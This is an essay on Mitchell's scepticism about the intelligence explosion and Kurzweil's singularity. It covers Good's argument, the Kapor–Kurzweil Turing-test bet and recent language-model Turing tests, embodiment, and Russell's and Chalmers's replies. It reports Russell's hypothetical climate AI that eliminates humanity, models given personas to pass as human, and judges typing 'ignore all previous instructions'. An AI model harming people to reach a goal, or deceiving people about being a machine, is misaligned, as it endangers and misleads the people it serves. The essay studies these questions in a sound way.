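# Melanie Mitchell's scepticism about the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's singularity

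## Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's singularity, 1965 to 2005

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence, especially how people and programs form concepts and see analogies. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 with a thesis on Copycat, a program that made analogies. Her supervisor was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. She taught at Portland State University from 2004 to 2020 and then became a professor at the Santa Fe Institute.

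Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) explains to general readers how programs recognise images, play games and process language, and where they fail. It also argues that nobody needs to worry soon about machines overtaking people. Mitchell thought general intelligence, the ability to cope with new problems across many fields, was a long way off. She did not see superintelligence "anywhere on the horizon". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

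Chapter 3 discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to match people by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence transforms human life irreversibly. Mitchell wrote that his predictions seemed "ridiculously optimistic". The chapter also quotes an older argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Mitchell presents as Kurzweil's starting point. The two men's conclusions sound alike, but their arguments are quite different, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

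### Good's argument

Good was a British mathematician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about brains, memory and meaning. Laid out in steps, it is this:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good called it an ultraintelligent machine.
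2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can and, since people designed it, better machines than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote only that the machine "could design even better machines". Step 3 adds that people designed the first one, and the step doesn't follow without that clause.

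Good spent little effort on whether anyone could build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He gave no calculation to support this. His guesses about design have held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, good at ordinary language, that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does.

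The weak point is step 4. Each machine has to improve on the last by enough to keep the loop going, a premise Good neither stated nor defended. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before (leaving aside what the unit would be). After fifty generations, the newest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good argued, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began.

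Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't follow from the premises he gave. His closing section is more modest, and he labelled its contents as mainly his own opinion. There he judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. Nobody did, and that counts against Good as a forecaster, but it does little to weaken his argument, which has no dates in it.

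Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, built on Good's paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and called the event the singularity. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might fail to happen, and came close to the premise Good left out. If engineers proved unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware progress would level off and no runaway would start.

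### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil starts his argument with the falling cost of computing. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns, and attributes it to people using each stage of a technology to build the next one faster. He repeated this explanation in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013).

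Most forecasters miss this, on his account. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complained that people have always expected the future to look much like their present. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, put a figure on the mistake. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, he wrote, the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Plain doubling every ten years works out nearer 15,000, which hardly weakens the point.)

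To turn the trend into dates, Kurzweil used the human brain as a target and estimated its capacity at about 10^16 calculations per second. His 2001 essay, as quoted by the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way (2004), predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the capacity of one human brain in 2023.

Kurzweil agreed that speed alone doesn't make a mind. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which meant scanning it in enough detail to work out how it operates and then copying that. He argued that scanning resolution was doubling every year and that working models soon followed the data. Hofstadter had wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's is. Kurzweil answered that researchers had already modelled neurons and substantial regions of the brain. He predicted that, with the hardware and software available, a machine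 would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a bet on that date. In the test, a judge must tell a machine from a person through typed conversation alone.

The later date comes from a separate sum. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from the book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second. The world spends 10^12 dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
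- All living human brains together also come to about 10^26, which is 10^10 people at 10^16 each.
- By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10^26 on its own. A year's new hardware then has a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil places the singularity there.

AI Impacts found no clear reason why the disruption should wait for the figure of a billion, when machines would already be adding computing power equal to all of humanity's every year in the early 2030s. The argument has a more serious gap on the software side. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but AI Impacts pointed out that he never measured that growth in years or compared it with the growth of hardware. The 2029 date depends on the software being ready in time, and his calculation doesn't show that it will be.

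The hardware half also requires growth to speed up. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings, or one roughly every five or six months, compared with the one a year Kurzweil had observed. The doubling time has to keep shrinking, which he expects and calls "double" exponential growth. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, he still expects AI to pass human level by the end of the decade and the singularity to arrive by 2045.

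### A trend and a loop

Good's explosion comes out of a loop, in which machines improve machines. Kurzweil's dates come off a trend line. A small equation brings out how much this matters. Let I stand for machine intelligence, and suppose the machines do the research themselves, so that the speed of improvement depends on how intelligent they already are:

dI/dt = I^p, starting from I = 1

The exponent p expresses the returns to research effort, that is, how much AI improves for each increase in the research work put into it. With p = 1/2 the solution is I = (1 + t/2)^2. With p = 1 it is e^t. With p = 2 it is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The contrast is easiest to see in the time each doubling takes:

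| Intelligence rises from | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Every column has feedback, but only the last one explodes. With p = 1/2, the machines keep improving themselves forever, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Any p above 1 eventually leads to an explosion, at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 10 for p = 1.1. The equation is a toy model. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and p could well fall as the easy improvements run out.

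The curve in the middle column, e^t, also appears if the machines contribute nothing and human engineers, with ever larger budgets, put in work that itself grows as e^t. So decades of steady doubling in computer power, Kurzweil's main evidence, can't show whether machine intelligence was feeding back into its own improvement, and we can extrapolate the trend without assuming that it was. Kurzweil's explanation of the trend does include a feedback loop, in which people use today's computers to design tomorrow's. But by his own figures that process has been running since 1910, and people have done the thinking.

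Kurzweil also does not predict an actual infinity. He wrote that growth rates "will still be finite", but so extreme that they seem to rupture history. The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar point in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential, and Felten thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows that way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the human population had, with its growth rate rising from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano accepted that such acceleration has to stop somewhere, but asked whether growth could reach 10 or 100 percent a year first, since most people would call that a singularity anyway. His framing seems better because it leaves two things to measure, the value of p in AI research and how long that value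 holds up.

### Mitchell, Hofstadter and the chess prediction

Mitchell's chapter quotes Good but does not critique his argument. She disputes Kurzweil's trends and dates there, but the dates depend so little on Good's loop that she could be right about all of them without refuting it. She criticised the loop itself in a newspaper essay the same year and in a 2021 paper.

Mitchell's former supervisor, Hofstadter, took Kurzweil much more seriously. Mitchell opens the book with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where Hofstadter told about twenty of the company's engineers that he was "terrified". He strongly doubted the premise of the singularity, but he said of Kurzweil and those who agreed with him, "maybe their timescale is off, but maybe they're right", and he did not want his children to live to see it. His worry went back at least to 1999, when he brought researchers together at Indiana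 University to discuss whether superintelligent machines were coming. He held a second such meeting at Stanford a year later.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that no program would ever beat every human chess player unless it had general intelligence. Kurzweil had predicted a computer champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly by searching ahead through vast numbers of moves, and it could only play chess. Hofstadter later admitted to a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

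Kurzweil's correct prediction about chess is weak evidence for his 2045 date, though. Chess was close to an ideal case for extrapolating from hardware, because faster machines could search further ahead and so played better. In 2009 Kurzweil also predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, lists this among the predictions that don't seem to have worked out.

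Hofstadter most feared that creativity and emotion would prove too easy to produce, not that machines would take over. A program called EMI had composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin. When he had a pianist play it at the Eastman School of Music alongside a little-known mazurka by Chopin, many of the music faculty thought the program's piece was the real one. He told Mitchell that if a small chip could do that, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

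Mitchell left the Google meeting puzzled. She had found Kurzweil's books "largely ridiculous" and did not expect machines with general human-level intelligence within a century. Several of the Google researchers, whom she respected, expected them within thirty years, and hearing this made her re-examine her own views. Hofstadter became a vocal critic of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but later changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* excerpts the interview in which he did so, saying publicly much of what he had said privately since at least 2014. Mitchell had heard these views from him years earlier and came away far less worried than he was.

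## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test, 2002 to 2026

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 with the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the earlier of Kurzweil's two dates, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

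### The rules

Turing never settled how long the conversation should last or who should judge it. Kurzweil, in consultation with Kapor, filled in the details in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A trial has three judges, one computer and three human foils, who, like the computer, try to come across as human. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Candidates may invent their life stories. Neither the judges nor the foils may use machine intelligence, even on an outside computer.

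The computer then has to succeed on two counts:

1. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. At least two of the three judges must label the computer human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
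|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer ties with foil B and beats foil C, so it passes the ranking half. The labels decide the rest. If judges 1 and 3 label it human and judge 2 labels it a machine, it passes the whole trial. If only judge 1 labels it human, it fails. (That would be a strange result here, since judges 2 and 3 would have ranked a real person below something they took for a machine, but the rules allow it.)

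The ranking is usually the harder half to pass. If each judge labels only the candidate ranked 1 a machine, any computer that passes the ranking has also fooled at least two judges. But a computer that all three judges rank 2 has fooled them all and still fails the ranking, however they rank the foils.

Even a computer that imitated humans perfectly could easily fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, it would pass in 36 of 64 cases, or 56 percent. It would always pass with a median rank of 3 or 4, which happens in half of all cases, and always fail with a median of 1. With a median of 2, it would pass only for some combinations of the foils' ranks, which add another 4 cases in 64.

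A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how to combine their results. The choice matters because, if the trials are independent, a perfect imitator would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two, and an 18 percent chance of passing all three.

A committee of three would have to settle this. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, hold two of the seats and choose the third member together. The committee also picks the judges, and the rules don't require them to be experts. Kurzweil or another member can call a session before 2029 if they find the money for it.

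### Kapor's case and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a judge can ask about any part of human life, and that people know most of it because they have lived it in a body. He also argued that emotion limits what people can think. In his view, most of what people know about life is tacit knowledge, which they gain from experience and never put into words. Because this knowledge is not in books, a machine that had read a whole library would still give itself away to "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kapor allowed that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win a quiz show, because these depend on recalling facts.

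Kapor also doubted that the brain is a computer in the sense Kurzweil needed. People once compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the computer metaphor to be abandoned too. Hormones regulate emotion, and emotion regulates thought, so copying the brain's information processing might leave out something essential.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil answered that machines would have bodies too, in the physical world or in virtual reality. He said that emotion would be the main target of efforts to reverse engineer the brain, and that the hormonal system was far simpler than the brain. He called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument, but answered that AI systems would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing huge amounts of human interaction over the web.

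Machines learned to converse in a way neither man described. Developers trained neural networks to predict the next word across enormous collections of text, then used feedback to shape the replies. They did not need a scanned brain, emotions copied from one, or a virtual body. Kurzweil did expect an AI to read all human literature and millions of websites, but only after a design based largely on the brain had given it basic language. Instead, the networks learned basic language from the text too. Kapor had dismissed learning from scanned books, which was close to the method that worked, and he underestimated how far text alone could take a machine. It is not yet known whether text alone is enough for a machine to pass the bet's full test.

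### Eugene Goostman and Mitchell's standard

In her 2019 book, Mitchell contrasts the bet's rules with those of a much easier contest held in London in 2014. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its clumsy English and ignorance. It fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test.

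They took their pass mark from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not Turing's criterion. He asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as they are in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson chatted with the program and wrote in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* that every existing chatbot fell far below the level of Turing's sample dialogue, in which the machine discusses whether Dickens's Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to Christmas. Kurzweil was also unimpressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript of his own conversation with Goostman and expected a long run of dubious claims of a pass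 before a real one. *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, an essay on an LSE blog, set a far higher bar than the bet's, arguing that a machine should be indistinguishable from a person for a lifetime if need be.

In his case for the bet, Kurzweil argued that no "set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. Mitchell cautiously agreed. She had not expected general human-level intelligence within a century, so by the standard she accepted in 2019, a pass under strict rules before 2030 would be strong evidence that she was badly wrong.

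### Language models take the test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known experiments. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked for five minutes to a single partner, either a person or a program. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent. The weakness of this format is that a judge can call everybody human.

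For their next experiment they made the judges choose. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. The judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the human. Across 1,023 games, judges picked the program over the person at these rates:

| Program | With a persona | Without |
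|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in under five words and doesn't pretend to know much. In both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance.

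The persona is also the best reason not to read too much into the result. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the underlying model any more intelligent, so the judges must have been responding in good part to style. The median game had only eight messages, and terse replies give a judge little evidence. Jones and Bergen don't think tricks can fully explain the result, because the program had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. They also regard its ability to adopt a persona as part of its capability. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show how convincing the nineteen-year-old persona would be after two hours.

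Jones and Bergen (2026) later added a round of fifteen-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In this round, 205 people played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place and became the third system that judges picked over the real person at least half the time. However, one sign that time helps judges came from the original five-minute games, in which they did better against LLaMa when the conversations were longer.

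A Finnish experiment from May 2026 gave people even more time, with 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes each. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with less training text and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. The judge typed questions, and both a person and the model answered them. The model had written its own instructions for seeming human, and the researchers told it to match the length of the person's answers.

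At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges cited everyday Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice. The researchers counted the result as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance, but 36 games is a small sample. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 95 percent interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so they may have had a moderate ability to spot the model. The long games also had a median of only five questions, partly because each participant was judging one game while answering in another.

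On the whole, these experiments also count against Kapor's argument from experience. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, and suggested this was because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Evidently, much of what Kapor thought was unwritten has been written down well enough for a short chat. The Finnish judges did slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, emotions and other signs of a personal self, but no better than chance when they relied on physical surroundings. Kapor's best support comes from an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe. The model's answers had the right slang and facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Kapor may need judges who share an unusual experience with the foils.

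### How close the experiments come to the bet

None of the three meets the bet's main terms:

| Term of the bet | Five-minute games, 2025 | Fifteen-minute games, 2026 | Finnish games, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation by text | Met | Met | Met |
| Two hours with each candidate | Missed: 5 minutes shared by two candidates | Missed: 15 minutes shared by two | Missed: 30 to 100 minutes, median of five questions |
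| Three foils beside the computer | Missed: one | Missed: one | Missed: one |
| Three judges for the same candidates | Missed: one | Missed: one | Missed: one |
| At least two of three judges label the computer human | Not tested: judges chose between two candidates | Not tested: same reason | Not tested: same reason |
| Computer's median rank matches or beats two foils' | Not tested: no ranking | Not tested: no ranking | Not tested: no ranking |
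| Committee runs at least three trials | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The shortage of time seems the most serious of these. In two hours with one candidate, a judge can return to an earlier answer, check a life story for contradictions and use tactics that few of the lay judges tried. In the five-minute games, judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions.

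None of the experiments used expert judges either, though the bet doesn't require them. Jones and Bergen proposed testing experts next, to find out whether anybody can reliably spot the machine. In their own data, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made judges more accurate.

Mitchell has not clearly withdrawn her 2019 view, but she seems to give the test less weight now. She told Communications of the ACM that the idea of the Turing test "has been taken too literally". This is compatible with her book, in which she agreed with Kurzweil only about a properly designed test. Jones and Bergen cite her 2024 essay in Science, *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence*, to support the view that the side-by-side format is harder for machines than the single-partner one. They call the test a measure of humanlikeness and not a direct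 test of intelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI centre at Cambridge, describes the test as largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago, although it still influences debates about general intelligence and superintelligence.

As of December 2026 the bet is open, and nobody appears to have held a session under its rules. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked whether an AI would meet the bet's terms in time. In an undated reading, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85 percent. A separate question, on when an AI would first pass any "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, had a central estimate of May 2029, with a range extending to October 2033.

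The 85 percent figure looks a little high. If the committee decided that a computer must pass all three trials in a session, even a perfect imitator would probably fail. The foundation also doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. A model that judges find more convincing than real people, as they found GPT-4.5 in five-minute conversations, would have better odds than a perfect imitator.

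## Mitchell on body, emotion and common sense, 2019 to 2026, and the replies

Kapor bet that a machine without a human body and human emotions would fail to pass as human in conversation. Mitchell has used similar points to argue more broadly that emotion, social life and perhaps a body are part of what makes intelligence general.

### The 2019 essay

Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, an essay for The New York Times in October 2019, was answering the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate system with orders to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, which decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell doubted that anything could be so clever and so obtuse at once. Her argument runs roughly like this:

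1. Human general intelligence is one strongly integrated system. Emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense can't easily be separated from the rest.
2. Some of its apparent defects, such as emotion and "irrational" bias, may be what makes it general. They evolved largely so that people could live in groups, and without them people might be "narrow savants".
3. A generally intelligent machine would need these traits too, at least if it operates in the human world.
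4. So there may be no such thing as a machine with a person's flexibility, a computer's speed and precision, and no human limitations. Superintelligence of that kind "may be a myth".

Mitchell didn't name Good in the essay, but she disputed his first premise, that people can build an ultraintelligent machine. She didn't dispute his second, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. She accepted that people might one day build a machine with general intelligence, though she expected this to take "many decades, if not centuries". She doubted that such a machine could then shed its human limits and advance rapidly.

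She was open about how firm this was: "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence comes with these shortcomings.

### Can a thinking computer add fast?

To make her conclusion plausible, Mitchell borrowed a question from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons carry out elaborate calculations all the time, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. At the level of thought, people have no access to the neural activity that produces their thoughts. Hofstadter considered this lucky, since access would leave us "addle-brained", and he saw no reason why an intelligent program should be different.

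This was a rather good guess about language models. The chips that run them perform trillions of multiplications a second, yet early models often got long multiplications wrong. The chip's arithmetic produces the model's text, but the model can't use it to add up a bill.

But a shopper can use a calculator, and a language model can send the sum to a calculator program or write and run code. Hofstadter's barrier remains, because the shopper and the model get only the answer and have no access to the workings of the circuits that produced it. So a machine could think in a humanlike way and still draw on a computer's speed and precision, which is much of what Mitchell called a myth. It would still need the judgement to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense.

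### The evidence about bodies

The 2019 essay offers little evidence for its picture of human intelligence, but Mitchell supplied some in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper describes four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident, and the last is that intelligence is all in the brain. On this view, thinking is information processing, and the body only delivers the inputs and carries out the outputs. Kurzweil relied on this view when he treated the brain's computing capacity as a target for machines. Mitchell's own example, on which she commented "No body needed!", was a report whose author thought 10^15 operations per second were probably enough to match the brain, given the right software.

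Against this she set embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on having a body that perceives, acts and feels. She cited several kinds of evidence:

- In neuroscience, researchers have found rich links between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control the senses and movement. Abstract thinking also seems to use neural "maps" based on the body.
- In psychology, results suggest that many abstract concepts, and perhaps all of them, rest on internal models of physical things.
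- In linguistics, researchers point to the physical metaphors that fill everyday language, as when people grasp an idea or give someone a warm welcome.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), a post on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, accepted much of this but argued that it hardly mattered. If the body does some of the thinking, the post reasoned, a machine will need more computing power to make up for it, perhaps 2, 10 or 100 times as much. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, even a factor of 100 would take less than seven years. But this misses Mitchell's argument that bodies give concepts their content, which faster chips don't supply.

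A commenter under the review made a better argument, that bodies matter because they let a learner run experiments. A robot that pushes a block one way and then another can compare the results knowing that only the push has changed, which it can't do by watching hours of video. This seems to be the best reason to expect a machine without a body to struggle, but it also suggests substitutes for a body. The commenter thought an accurate simulation might work, and that a robot body need not look human. A machine that designs software could make the same kind of comparison by running its programs on a computer.

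If a body turns out to be necessary, engineers can try to build one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this point in *Munk AI debate* (2023), after Mitchell argued in a public debate that AI poses no existential threat. He noted that people were already working on embodied AI and on most of the other ingredients that sceptics consider missing. He thought nobody should be 99 percent sure that any such advance was more than thirty years away.

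### From human minds to all minds

Mitchell draws a conclusion about machines from evidence that comes entirely from people. Evolution added abstract thought to brains that already controlled bodies. It would probably have reused the existing parts whether or not thought requires a body, so we should expect links between thinking and movement. These links help explain how people think, but they are weak evidence that nothing could think without a body.

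Mitchell wrote that it was "not at all clear" that the attributes of human intelligence can be separated, and she listed how far they can be disentangled among the open questions. Her 2019 claim covered only machines "that operate in our human world". A machine that spends its time designing chips and training methods in a data centre might barely operate in that world.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, went a little further. Human learning depends on curiosity, on habits such as watching where other people look, and on aims such as cooperation and imitation. The report's summary of Mitchell's talk says it would be "too hasty" to dismiss these as quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. That is fair, but it would be just as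 hasty to assume that all of them are needed. Curiosity is a good candidate, since a learner that chooses its own data needs some way to choose. The need for sleep is a much weaker candidate. Mitchell mentioned it in 2019 as one of the limits that an imagined superintelligence would lack.

The LessWrong review contains another objection that applies even if Mitchell is right about what general intelligence requires. Systems that learn from human data pick up human biases by default, and researchers in AI ethics work hard to remove them. If general intelligence needs those biases and the culture that goes with them, machines are already acquiring both. Mitchell could answer that reproducing a bias differs from having the emotion behind it, but she would then have to explain what the emotion contributes to intelligence that the learned behaviour does not.

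### Common sense and goals

In the 2019 essay, Mitchell argued that a generally intelligent machine's goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, as it became part of human society. In her view, common sense and social judgement would then keep it from doing something like wiping out humanity to fix the climate.

Before her essay appeared, Russell had already answered a similar argument, that a sufficiently intelligent system will arrive at the right goals by itself, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book. He replied with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a self-driving car doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected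 that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might well understand them, but said it wouldn't regard them as problems.

In a later podcast debate with Russell, Mitchell maintained that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. But understanding what people mean is different from caring about it. Byrnes described this difference as one between two kinds of common sense. One is knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and the other is knowing that it's bad to murder your friend and take his stuff. High-functioning sociopaths have the first kind and are aware of the second, but it doesn't motivate them.

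Byrnes's example is more telling than Russell's car because it involves people, in whom Mitchell says the parts are closely integrated. Sociopaths have bodies and at least some emotions, so the example separates only one part from the others, but that is the part Mitchell relied on to keep a clever machine safe.

Most of this dispute is about whether superintelligence would be dangerous rather than whether it could arise. It does bear on Good's loop through motivation, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build the machines, or the machines might decide not to build their successors, perhaps because they saw that doing so was against their own interests. If general intelligence does bring social judgement with it, as Mitchell argued, that could give machines a reason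 to stop. But Chalmers also thought that a single machine that greatly valued making better machines might be enough to produce an intelligence explosion, if it came first.

### What Good's loop needs

Of all the skills of an ultraintelligent machine, Good's loop uses only one, designing machines. Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". He assumed some ability, which he called G, with two properties:

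- People can create a system that has more G than they have.
- Each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.

If nothing interferes, G then explodes. His example was programming ability. The argument doesn't require the system to have a body, a sense of self or social skills, so one of Mitchell's narrow savants would be enough if its skill were designing machines. The proportionate increase is a strong assumption, but it concerns the returns to research effort, and Mitchell's argument about human traits doesn't address it.

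Her argument is stronger against the next step, the idea that other abilities would rise with programming ability. An explosion in programming ability would matter much more if they did. Chalmers thought this more plausible for science than for happiness, and regarded the general question as open. He suggested that a system with great design skill might build other systems with the abilities it lacked. But if Mitchell is right that human abilities depend on one another, the explosion might produce systems that are brilliant at engineering but have poor social judgement, fairly similar to the climate machine that worried Russell.

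Even if Mitchell is right and any generally intelligent machine must be much like a person, including the moods and biases, its owners could still copy it and run it on faster hardware. Chalmers pointed out that emulated brains (close simulations of human ones) running on fast machines or in large clusters might find a route to greater intelligence much sooner than people could, although better emulation alone would not make them more intelligent.

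Chalmers also described a "speed explosion", which requires no gain in intelligence at all. Imagine machines of human ability that design computer chips and also run on them. Each doubling in chip speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed would in theory be infinite. Physics rules that out, and the pattern would probably break long before then, because factories and laboratory tests don't speed up along with the designers. Still, a humanlike mind could become many times faster before it reached those limits. Hofstadter's barrier wouldn't prevent this. A mind doesn't need access to its own circuits to benefit when someone replaces them with faster ones.

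### A proof from a model without a body

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented faster algorithms for two classic problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, which takes about n^2 steps by the standard method. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n^3 steps by the standard method. Decades of work had brought only slight improvements, and theorists had adopted the hypotheses that no substantially faster methods exist. They then used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, which refutes both hypotheses.

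A research model at the AI company Anthropic found the underlying algorithm. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster way to solve the problem, first for average cases and then for the worst ones. It produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input.

The algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. The trick is to find the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries of the answer and skip them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. They simplified and strengthened the model's algorithm and used known results to apply it to the two problems. An Anthropic model then verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.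 As with Hofstadter's calculator, the model got its precision from a separate tool.

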